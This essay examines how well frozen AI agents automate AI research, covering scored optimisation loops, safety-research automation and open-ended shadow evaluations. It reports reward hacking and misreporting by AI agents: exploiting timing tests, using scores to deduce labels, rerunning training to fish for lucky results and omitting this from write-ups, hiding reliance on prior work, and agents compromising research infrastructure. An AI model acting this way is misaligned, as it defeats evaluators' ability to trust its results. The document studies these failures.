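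AI systems and people share the work of analysis and design. In analysis, agents can trace a crash to its cause, but Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which results to trust. In design, Claude can choose its own method for reaching a goal, and AISI reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People generally choose the problem and judge whether the ideas are worth pursuing. The companies have published less about communication, apart from the technical help that agents now give researchers.

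People still make most of the decisions. At OpenAI, they set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. At Anthropic, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends, although the company has begun testing whether Claude can suggest better next steps. Delegating the other phases has given people more of these decisions to make. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

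## What can frozen agents discover when progress can be scored automatically?

A frozen model needs the least help from people when a program can score each attempt, because the agent can try an idea, read the score and try another without waiting for anyone to judge the result. Google DeepMind announced an influential early system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It kept a pool of programs, used Gemini models to propose changes to them, tested each new version automatically and built on the best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up some of the code for training Gemini, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%.

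### Karpathy's loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler system called *autoresearch*. Karpathy (2026) describes the idea as giving an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" and letting it experiment overnight. The setup is about 630 lines of code that train a small language model on one GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models train. Each round has six steps:

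1. The agent reads the training code and its instructions.
2. It proposes a change, such as a different type of layer, and edits the code.
3. The edited code trains the small model for five minutes.
4. A fixed test measures the *loss*, which is how badly the small model predicts text it has not seen.
5. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code.
6. The agent records what it tried and what happened, then starts again.

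Karpathy set the starting code, the five-minute limit, the test and the rule for keeping a change. He also gave the agent instructions, in a text file called program.md, on what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent decides only what to change in the code, so autoresearch is a strictly bounded task. The agent isn't improving itself, because it trains a different and far weaker model.

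Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster, though that model was still fairly small. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to adopt the method. He accepts that it will be harder to apply to their training code, which is vastly longer than 630 lines, but calls this "just engineering".

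The agent's weights did not change between experiments, but later experiments built on earlier ones because the code contained every change that had worked and the log listed those that had not. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a similar loop, treats the log as the agent's main memory across sessions. It also points out that the keep-or-discard rule makes the agent a greedy hill-climber. The agent accepts only changes that help immediately, so it can miss two changes that help only in combination.

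A single agent can get stuck this way. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a single-agent loop with teams of agents. Both started from a program that 50 earlier experiments had improved, and both could read a list of known dead ends. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. The teams, which worked in parallel on the model's design, its optimiser and its training schedule, found seven in 93. Their advantage was modest, because one of the seven appears to have been a repeat measurement of the starting program, and together the seven reduced the prediction error by about 0.5%.

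Some critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning AI models automatically. An early test partly supported them. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used Karpathy's task to compare language-model agents with older algorithms, which choose the next setting from statistics on previous trials. When people fixed the list of settings in advance, the older algorithms consistently won. Agents that could edit the code freely came closer but still lost, even with models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6. The language models had trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials, as one would expect of a system that has to reread its history every time. The best performer combined the two approaches, using a language model with only 0.8 billion weights.

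### Nine targets and a hundred experiments

Seven months later, a broader test with newer models produced a very different ranking. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, kept Karpathy's setup but changed the goal. Instead of lowering the loss, the agent has to make the small model cheaper in one of nine ways without letting its predictions get much worse. Some targets concern training, such as the time or memory it takes. Others concern the finished model, such as its number of weights or how fast it generates text. For a training program *p*, the agent's problem is to

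minimise Target(*p*), subject to BPB(*p*) < 1.05 and Resources(*p*) within set limits.

BPB, or bits per byte, measures prediction error, and lower is better. The limit of 1.05 is slightly above the starting program's score, so that agents have room to try structural changes. The resource limits stop an agent from improving one measure by worsening another. In the search for the smallest model, for example, the program may not use more computation per token or more memory than the original.

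Each search allowed 100 experiments, each training for up to ten minutes on one GPU. Chen and colleagues tried six scaffolds with both Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the Opus 5 group, they also ran TPE, an older tuning algorithm that could only adjust settings on a fixed list. The table gives some of that group's results. Each row comes from separate searches, so no single program achieved all the gains.

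| Target | Starting program | Best agent result | Sequential Search | TPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 50.33 | 13.20 | 15.15 | 26.35 |
| Training time to reach the quality limit (seconds) | 600 | 210 | 210 | 510 |
| Operations per training token (millions) | 239.08 | 52.15 | 56.66 | 100.27 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 43.96 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 5.95 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 50 | 99 | 231 |

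The agents cut the number of weights by almost three quarters. In the searches for smaller models, they discovered that they could replace eight separate blocks of the network with a single block applied eight times. They then found that the model should learn how strongly the block acts at each depth. Human researchers have recently been working on a similar idea. Sharing weights between layers is not new and was probably in the training data of the agents' models, but the agents adapted it to this program by experiment. TPE could not have found it because weight sharing was not on the list of settings. That is probably much of the reason TPE came last here, though the language models were also stronger than those in the earlier comparison.

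Sequential Search is the simplest scaffold. It holds one program, tries one change at a time, keeps the change if it helps, and shows the model the full history, including failures. It ranked second overall with both models. More elaborate scaffolds were less consistent. AutoScientists came first with Opus 5 but fifth out of six with GPT-6 Astra, when it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) warns that purpose-built scaffolds make it hard to separate the scaffold's contribution to a result from the model's. Sequential Search's rankings suggest that on tasks like these, a good frozen model and a plain record of results are enough to achieve most of the progress.

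The agents also gave up nearly as much quality as the limit allowed. In a set of shorter searches, Sequential Search reached 18.9 million weights with a BPB of 1.0497, just under the limit of 1.05. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2.0, it shrank the model to 0.69 million weights and the BPB rose to 1.9963. The smaller model predicts text much worse but still met the search's criteria, so whoever set the limit had to know how much quality was worth giving up.

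### What happened after ten minutes

The searches trained each program for at most ten minutes, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the winning programs also did well with longer training. They took six programs that agents had found while trying to reduce training time, tokens or updates, and trained them from scratch for an hour alongside the original. One reached the same quality in 30 minutes that the original reached in nearly 48, with 43% fewer tokens. It stayed ahead until about the 51st minute, but by the end of the hour the original had overtaken all six.

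The main reason was the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Programs usually start with a high rate and lower it over time, so that the model first learns quickly and then settles. The agents had chosen schedules that suited a short run, and the score did not reward quality at the 60th minute. In one program the rate fell to 2% of its starting value after about 27 minutes, and in another it reached zero after about 24. After that, those models learned little or nothing, while the original continued to improve.

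An experienced researcher would probably have adjusted the schedule before running the program for an hour, but the test did not allow changes. It fairly tested whether the unaltered programs worked at a longer scale, which made it a poor test of the ideas in them. To test the ideas, Chen and colleagues collected the discoveries from all nine targets into a library and gave it to an agent in a new search for better model quality, this time with an hour of training per program. The agent selected some of the ideas and simplified them. The resulting model had the same number of weights as the original and reached a BPB of 0.911 after an hour, compared with 0.930 for the original.

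Agents could also build directly on each other's programs. One search started with a program that an earlier search had cut to 14.1 million weights, and reduced its computation per token by a further 34% without adding weights. Another started with a program that already needed little computation and made it generate text eight times as fast. A third made the 14.1-million-weight program train 21% faster, but gave it 25% more weights.

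Progress accumulated here without any agent changing its weights, because code and short descriptions of ideas carried earlier discoveries into later searches. People still played an important part between searches. They chose the order of the targets, decided to build the library, and noticed that training for an hour was a different problem from training for ten minutes.

### Making training code faster

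Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. Claude Opus 4.5 later made it 16.5 times as fast, Opus 4.6 reached 34 times, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

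How much the code can be sped up depends heavily on how inefficient it is to start with, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the number as a real-world speed-up. Comparing the models is more informative, since they all had the same task. Their score rose about seventeenfold in a year, and each model was frozen when it took the test. So on this kind of work, improvement between model generations was enough to take Claude from slightly below a skilled person's half-day result to far above it.

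Some runs scored well by exploiting flaws in the test. Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the test, so the timed part only had to look up an answer. Anthropic checks the transcripts for tricks like this and excluded those runs from the final figure.

Mythos Preview also exceeded the equivalent of eight hours of expert work on every task in Anthropic's wider set of research tests. Even so, Anthropic judged that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. In an internal survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, reported weaknesses included taste, checking its own work and managing ambiguous week-long tasks. So a model can score very highly on bounded tasks and still have serious weaknesses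 in the rest of a researcher's job.

### A research problem with a score

The tasks so far mostly involve making existing code more efficient. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues instead gave agents a problem from AI safety research. If people ever have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they will need ways to train a strong system using a weaker judge. The study imitates this by having a small language model teach a larger one. One task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The small model is often wrong, and the agents have to train the larger model on its predictions without passing on its mistakes.

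The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, designed their own experiments and shared results through a forum. One of their methods first looked for a direction inside the larger model that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, then gave the teacher more weight where it agreed with that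 direction.

People had chosen the problem, designed the score and given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and progressed much more slowly, although they still achieved nearly three times the human result. More detailed instructions hurt performance. Agents that had to plan, code and test in a fixed order did less well than agents that could first run a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

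The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two researchers. They were tuning methods from earlier papers and probably worked little more than 100 hours in total, whereas the agents could invent any method. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they wanted, so their best result partly reflects fitting the test. Some agents exploited the test outright. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, or changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out the correct label. On a programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers running the study patched the system.

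Results on new data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics, but its programming results were worse than using no method.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also think that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

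A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had more success. The researchers had agents train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. This time the agents had to improve on several tests at once, and another test was hidden from them. The best methods also worked on the hidden test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could optimise for only one test, their results did not generalise. People may therefore be able to fix much of the transfer problem by designing a better score.

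In a trial close to production, also part of the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 are not nearly equal in safety overall.

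The agents in this study started a new session each round, carrying over only shared results, a survey of earlier research, and a file listing what each agent had tried and how it had scored. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, usually within a working day. However, the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while an agent team could pick its best from about 150 attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that feedback helps than that the agents had better ideas.

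### Checkable proofs

Mathematics offers another kind of automatic check. Once a proof is complete, other people or a computer can check every step, but there is no score that rises gradually as the agent gets closer.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two hypotheses on which computer scientists had built a large body of theory. The first concerned the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It held that no method could solve the problem for a list of *n* numbers in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. The second was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³ steps. The new methods lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which is too little to speed up any practical program but enough to disprove both hypotheses.

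Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened. Experts had long based other results on both hypotheses, so the model was not repeating something well known. If its weights were fixed, as those of Anthropic's released models are, the proof is good evidence that frozen models can produce original ideas where people can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about AI research in general, because an idea for training a better model rarely comes with a proof that it works.

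### What a cheap, trustworthy score replaces

Experience helps researchers partly by sparing them bad experiments. This matters less when experiments are quick to run and score. Karpathy's agent had 34 failures for every success, but at five minutes each, those failures took just under three hours. The same ratio would be prohibitively expensive if each experiment meant a month of training on thousands of chips. Running many short experiments can therefore make up for some of the research taste that a frozen model lacks, though it uses more compute.

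A trustworthy score also reduces how much the agent has to remember and interpret. The agent does not need to know why a change worked, because the improved code already contains the change. If someone has made sure the test is sound, the agent also does not have to decide whether a disappointing result means a bad idea or a bad test.

Agents can test fewer ideas when each experiment takes a long time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some harder safety failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, so agents could no longer test hundreds of fixes. Noise can also make scores unreliable. After one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It recorded one unusually fast time as a new best, even though its own notes listed a slower normal speed.

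Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents optimising systems for practical use, including one scored by how many relevant items appeared in its top six results. Adding more measures and explaining their purpose helped somewhat, but the agent never questioned its main target. Its early design choices also carried over into all the later runs. The campaign's best result came after a person redirected the work to use data on behaviour as well as content.

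Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in safety research that agents can score. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) cites the AI researcher Jerry Tworek's similar view that, as agents improve, the difficulty shifts from producing research to verifying it.

Agents can do some of that work too. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent searches for an open problem, confirms that nobody has solved it and writes a program to check new solutions. The surrounding software then tests the checker on at least four cases with known outcomes, including some that the checker must reject. People don't have to do anything between setting the general goal and reading the report. But by default the agent is told to look for problems whose best known answer is a number or object that a program can check exactly, and few decisions in an AI lab are like that.

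## Can frozen agents answer open-ended research questions?

Some developers have tested whether agents can do open-ended research alone by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. Others have given agents a real research question and compared the results with those of human experts.

### Papers sent to blind review

The best-known system for carrying out whole research projects is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024. It thinks of an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and assesses the result. Its developers submitted three papers by its second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, where reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a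 *Nature* news report, adds that the journal published results from an upgraded system in March 2026. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL 2025 conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why acceptances like these are weak evidence of research ability. Conferences receive so many papers that they often assign reviewers who are not experts on the topic, and they do not expect reviewers to check every technical detail. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its decisions were by having two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. The results implied that if NeurIPS had run the whole process again, it would have turned down roughly half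 of the papers it accepted.

AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each poor paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but one acceptance from three workshop submissions is weak evidence of how reliably the system produces good research.

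### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is at Princeton University, devised a different test, which they call a *shadow evaluation*. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. An agent received each paper's main question, but not the paper or its findings. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent cannot look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the question.

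One question, from researchers at AISI, was about chatbot personalities. Training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and the difference between the old and new weights can serve as a "cheerful" direction. The agent had to find out whether such directions can be used to measure, combine and control personality traits, and whether they affect behaviour that nobody trained for.

The other question, from a group at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects the loss of accuracy without access to the correct answers, but stays silent when the data change without reducing accuracy. The alarm also had to use a distinctive property of this type of model.

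Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web. They could start helper agents, keep a research log and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The authors gave these grades:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
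| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a directory was missing. People fixed one bug in OpenClaw itself, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

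The graders also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to what they had first tried themselves. The personality agent made a minor discovery that interested the graders. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. So the agents fell behind mainly after their initial ideas. Kirgis and colleagues sort the agents' mistakes into five kinds: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of resources, and neglect of instructions.

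### Where the projects went wrong

The personality agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It tested one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The researchers had seen agents stop exploring early during trial runs and had told them not to start writing for 48 hours, but a helper agent could waive the rule if it judged that they had explored enough.

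The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, relying mostly on artificial changes to its data. It then argued that nothing inside the model could help detect the problem. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few signals does not show that every signal would fail. The agent fell back on a simpler alarm based on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought it largely repeated published methods.

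David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called the experiments "bizarre". The agent had chosen five traits by hand, and its results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten. It measured traits such as cheerfulness mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the measure might show only that the training had worked.

AI reviewers had already made much of this criticism to the agents. One AI review of the alarm paper raised nearly the same objection as Nguyen, that six failed signals did not establish a general result. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Yet the agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also put too much weight on the most lenient reviewer, a tool from Stanford that recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*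 (2026) concludes from separate tests that this tool should not be trusted on its own.

Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had the time and money to do so and could have started a helper agent that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected its work again. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without a review.

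Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. This time the scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent did better at finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. The new scaffold kept the agent from stopping early, but the agent still managed its resources badly, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

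### How much two papers can show

The study tested only two questions, both from academic-style research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may depend more on improving well-defined scores. The graders were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. In a note not meant for the formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still answer the question well. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

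These problems probably did not decide the outcome. Anyone can see many of the papers' faults, including the excess pages and the claim that six failures prove a general rule. The AI reviewers had no answer of their own to defend, and most of them also rejected the papers. Their verdicts would be more convincing if they had also recognised a good paper, but the study did not include one.

The lack of a human comparison is a more serious limitation. The original authors had months, so their papers do not show what a skilled newcomer could have done in six days. A newcomer might also have written a weak paper, but probably would not have given up most of the exploration in the first five hours. The agents also had to submit something. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have pushed the agents towards writing up negative results, when it might have been more sensible to report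 that they had no paper yet.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's *InnovationEval* gives agents a scored research problem and leaves them to find the solution. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one GPU.

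This was strictly a bounded task because Epoch AI had fixed the measure of success, but it was closer to real research than adjusting a small program because the agents had to develop an idea, implement it, interpret the results and decide when to stop. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

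The comparison is harsh in that SDPO is a published success, while other attempts to improve post-training presumably failed. A typical human team with the same budget might also have failed to match it. Anthropic also deliberately limits what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not use it. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, the result understates the underlying model's ability.

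Access to the answer helped less than one might expect. By the time Epoch AI finished its report, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

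Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. Fable 5.1's negative results, for example, probably came from a mistake in the implementation or the settings, because others had already shown that SDPO worked. A researcher who trusted the paper would have looked for the mistake. Fable 5.1 apparently treated the failures as evidence against the method, much as the alarm agent had rejected its own ideas after weak tests.

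### Misleading write-ups

When Fable 5 and Sol could not make progress in InnovationEval, they kept repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary a little between runs because training is partly random, for example in the order of the data. If the scores for a useless method have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the method's average score. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore show an improvement that does not exist.

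The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both models described at length methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on. Owen and Bye point out that people then have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

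Comparing the paper with the code might not catch this. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng et al., 2026) defines fabrication in AI-written research as a mismatch between the paper's description of a method and the code, or between the reported results and what the code produces. The InnovationEval agents had run their methods and obtained their scores, but they misled the reader by leaving information out.

The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to exploit the grading, and the agents often dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. GPT-5.6 Sol was in both tests. In the shadow evaluation, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, but in InnovationEval it searched for lucky scores. With so few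 runs, the difference could be chance, but a likely explanation is that InnovationEval gave it a single number to raise.

Honest agents can also mislead people by misunderstanding their own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

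### Results from newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but for now the evidence on newer models comes from other tests. Hong and colleagues gave agents tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task in the test. Epoch AI had already removed one kind of simple chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions, tested in November, did not meet the employee standard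 either.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published the same month, added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though their performance on tasks with checkable answers kept improving quickly.

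Another November test, FrontierML, gave agents 25 machine-learning research challenges that required them to develop their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models fell below the target. They had only 12 hours, so the result is better evidence about short projects than about work lasting months. Newer models have clearly improved, and Owen and Bye think recent ones score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. But none of these tests has yet shown an agent reliably doing open-ended research to a professional standard.

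### Would months of learning have helped?

The worst mistakes in the shadow evaluations came early. The personality agent stopped exploring after five hours, and the alarm agent had rejected its main ideas after 14 hours. A person new to either project would have learned little about it in that time, so a good researcher who kept exploring would have been relying on judgment they already had. People develop that judgment over years of work, but a model might acquire it in training and remain frozen afterwards. These tests are therefore better evidence about the judgment models start with than about whether they need to learn on the job.

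The decision to reject ideas on thin evidence fits this explanation best. A good graduate student with no experience of the project would know that one small artificial dataset cannot rule out a hypothesis. Some of the missing knowledge was more specialised. Africa suspected that the agent had failed to produce emergent misalignment because its datasets were poor, and noted that such effects are "finicky to elicit by default". Someone who has tried to produce them knows not to trust a single failure. People learn this sort of lesson on the job, but this one is short enough that a colleague could have put it in the agent's instructions.

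The agents already had the relevant criticism in front of them but treated serious and minor faults as similarly important, so better memory would not have taught them when their work was good enough. Training on many papers with expert reviews might improve this judgment, and it would give an agent far more examples to learn from than months on one project. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could support such training.

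It is harder to say why the agents responded so uncreatively to setbacks. The study's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on an early conclusion. The original authors began with similar ideas and got further over several months, perhaps because they learned from the failures. The agents stopped too soon to show whether they could have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI test in which models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve. Although a board game differs from a research project, this result is some of the better evidence here that certain skills require more than time and notes.

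A scaffold could help agents abandon dead ends. After a set number of rejections, it could give the question to a fresh agent with a list of what had failed. A frozen model may even have an advantage here over a person, who can become attached to an approach after months of work and cannot choose to forget it. The scaffold would still need a sensible rule for when to restart, since Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO too early.

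Software can also enforce page limits and minimum exploration times. Budgets are harder to manage this way, because the agent has to know how much it can accomplish in a day. Kirgis and colleagues think models misjudge this because they learn from the writing of people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours as an agent can. An agent that learned on the job would probably correct the mistake after several long projects. But because the mistake applies to every project, a developer could instead train the next model on records of earlier ones.

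The agents' search for lucky scores has a different cause, because they knew what they were doing. Months of learning from the same score might make them better at finding them. A separate program could run the final method several times with new random settings and report the average, which would remove most of the benefit of searching for a lucky score.

An expert quoted by Huxiu thought that a tighter scaffold would fix some of the problems in the shadow evaluations, and most of the study's collaborators thought this was at least possible. But when the researchers asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the trial runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and fixed none of the underlying problems. Better scaffolds may therefore depend on human designers, at least for now.

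There is also some evidence that better frozen models help. Opus 4.8 wrote much better papers with extra reasoning than in trial runs without it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that when models were scored on how fast they could train a small image classifier, Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *InnovatorBench*, which tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, had already found impatience and poor resource management. Zhang and colleagues' *InnoGym*, which also tested older agents, found that some produced novel approaches that were not robust enough to bring large gains.

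### An experiment to separate the causes

The existing tests change too many things at once. The repeat of the alarm project used a different model and a different scaffold, so either could have changed the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same task. They had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, and the model is the most likely explanation for the difference.

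Shadow evaluations could work in the same way. Researchers would give the same unpublished question to several groups, starting with a basic frozen agent like those described above, and change one thing for each of the others:

| Change from the basic agent | What a clear improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| A newer frozen model | The old model lacked judgment that training can supply |
| A scaffold that enforces budgets, exploration and restarts | Much of the problem was poor project management |
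| The original authors' notes from their first months, without the answer | The agent lacked project knowledge that notes can carry |
| Further training on those notes | The agent uses such knowledge better when it is in the weights |
| A skilled human newcomer with the same six days | People start with judgment that the agent lacks |

If the newcomers also failed, six days would probably be too short for a fair test. Researchers could test learning on the job more directly by giving agents ten related questions in a row. One group would start each question afresh, a second would keep notes, and a third would have its weights updated after every question. If only the third group did better on the tenth question than on the first, that would be strong evidence for continual learning.

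Graders should not know which papers came from people, and each question would need outside graders as well as the researchers who originally worked on it. At $3,000 per run, testing the five kinds of agent in the table on ten questions would cost $150,000 in model use, plus GPU time. An AI company could easily afford that, but it would be harder to find ten groups of researchers willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading six papers each.

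## Can training capture what experienced AI researchers know but do not write down?

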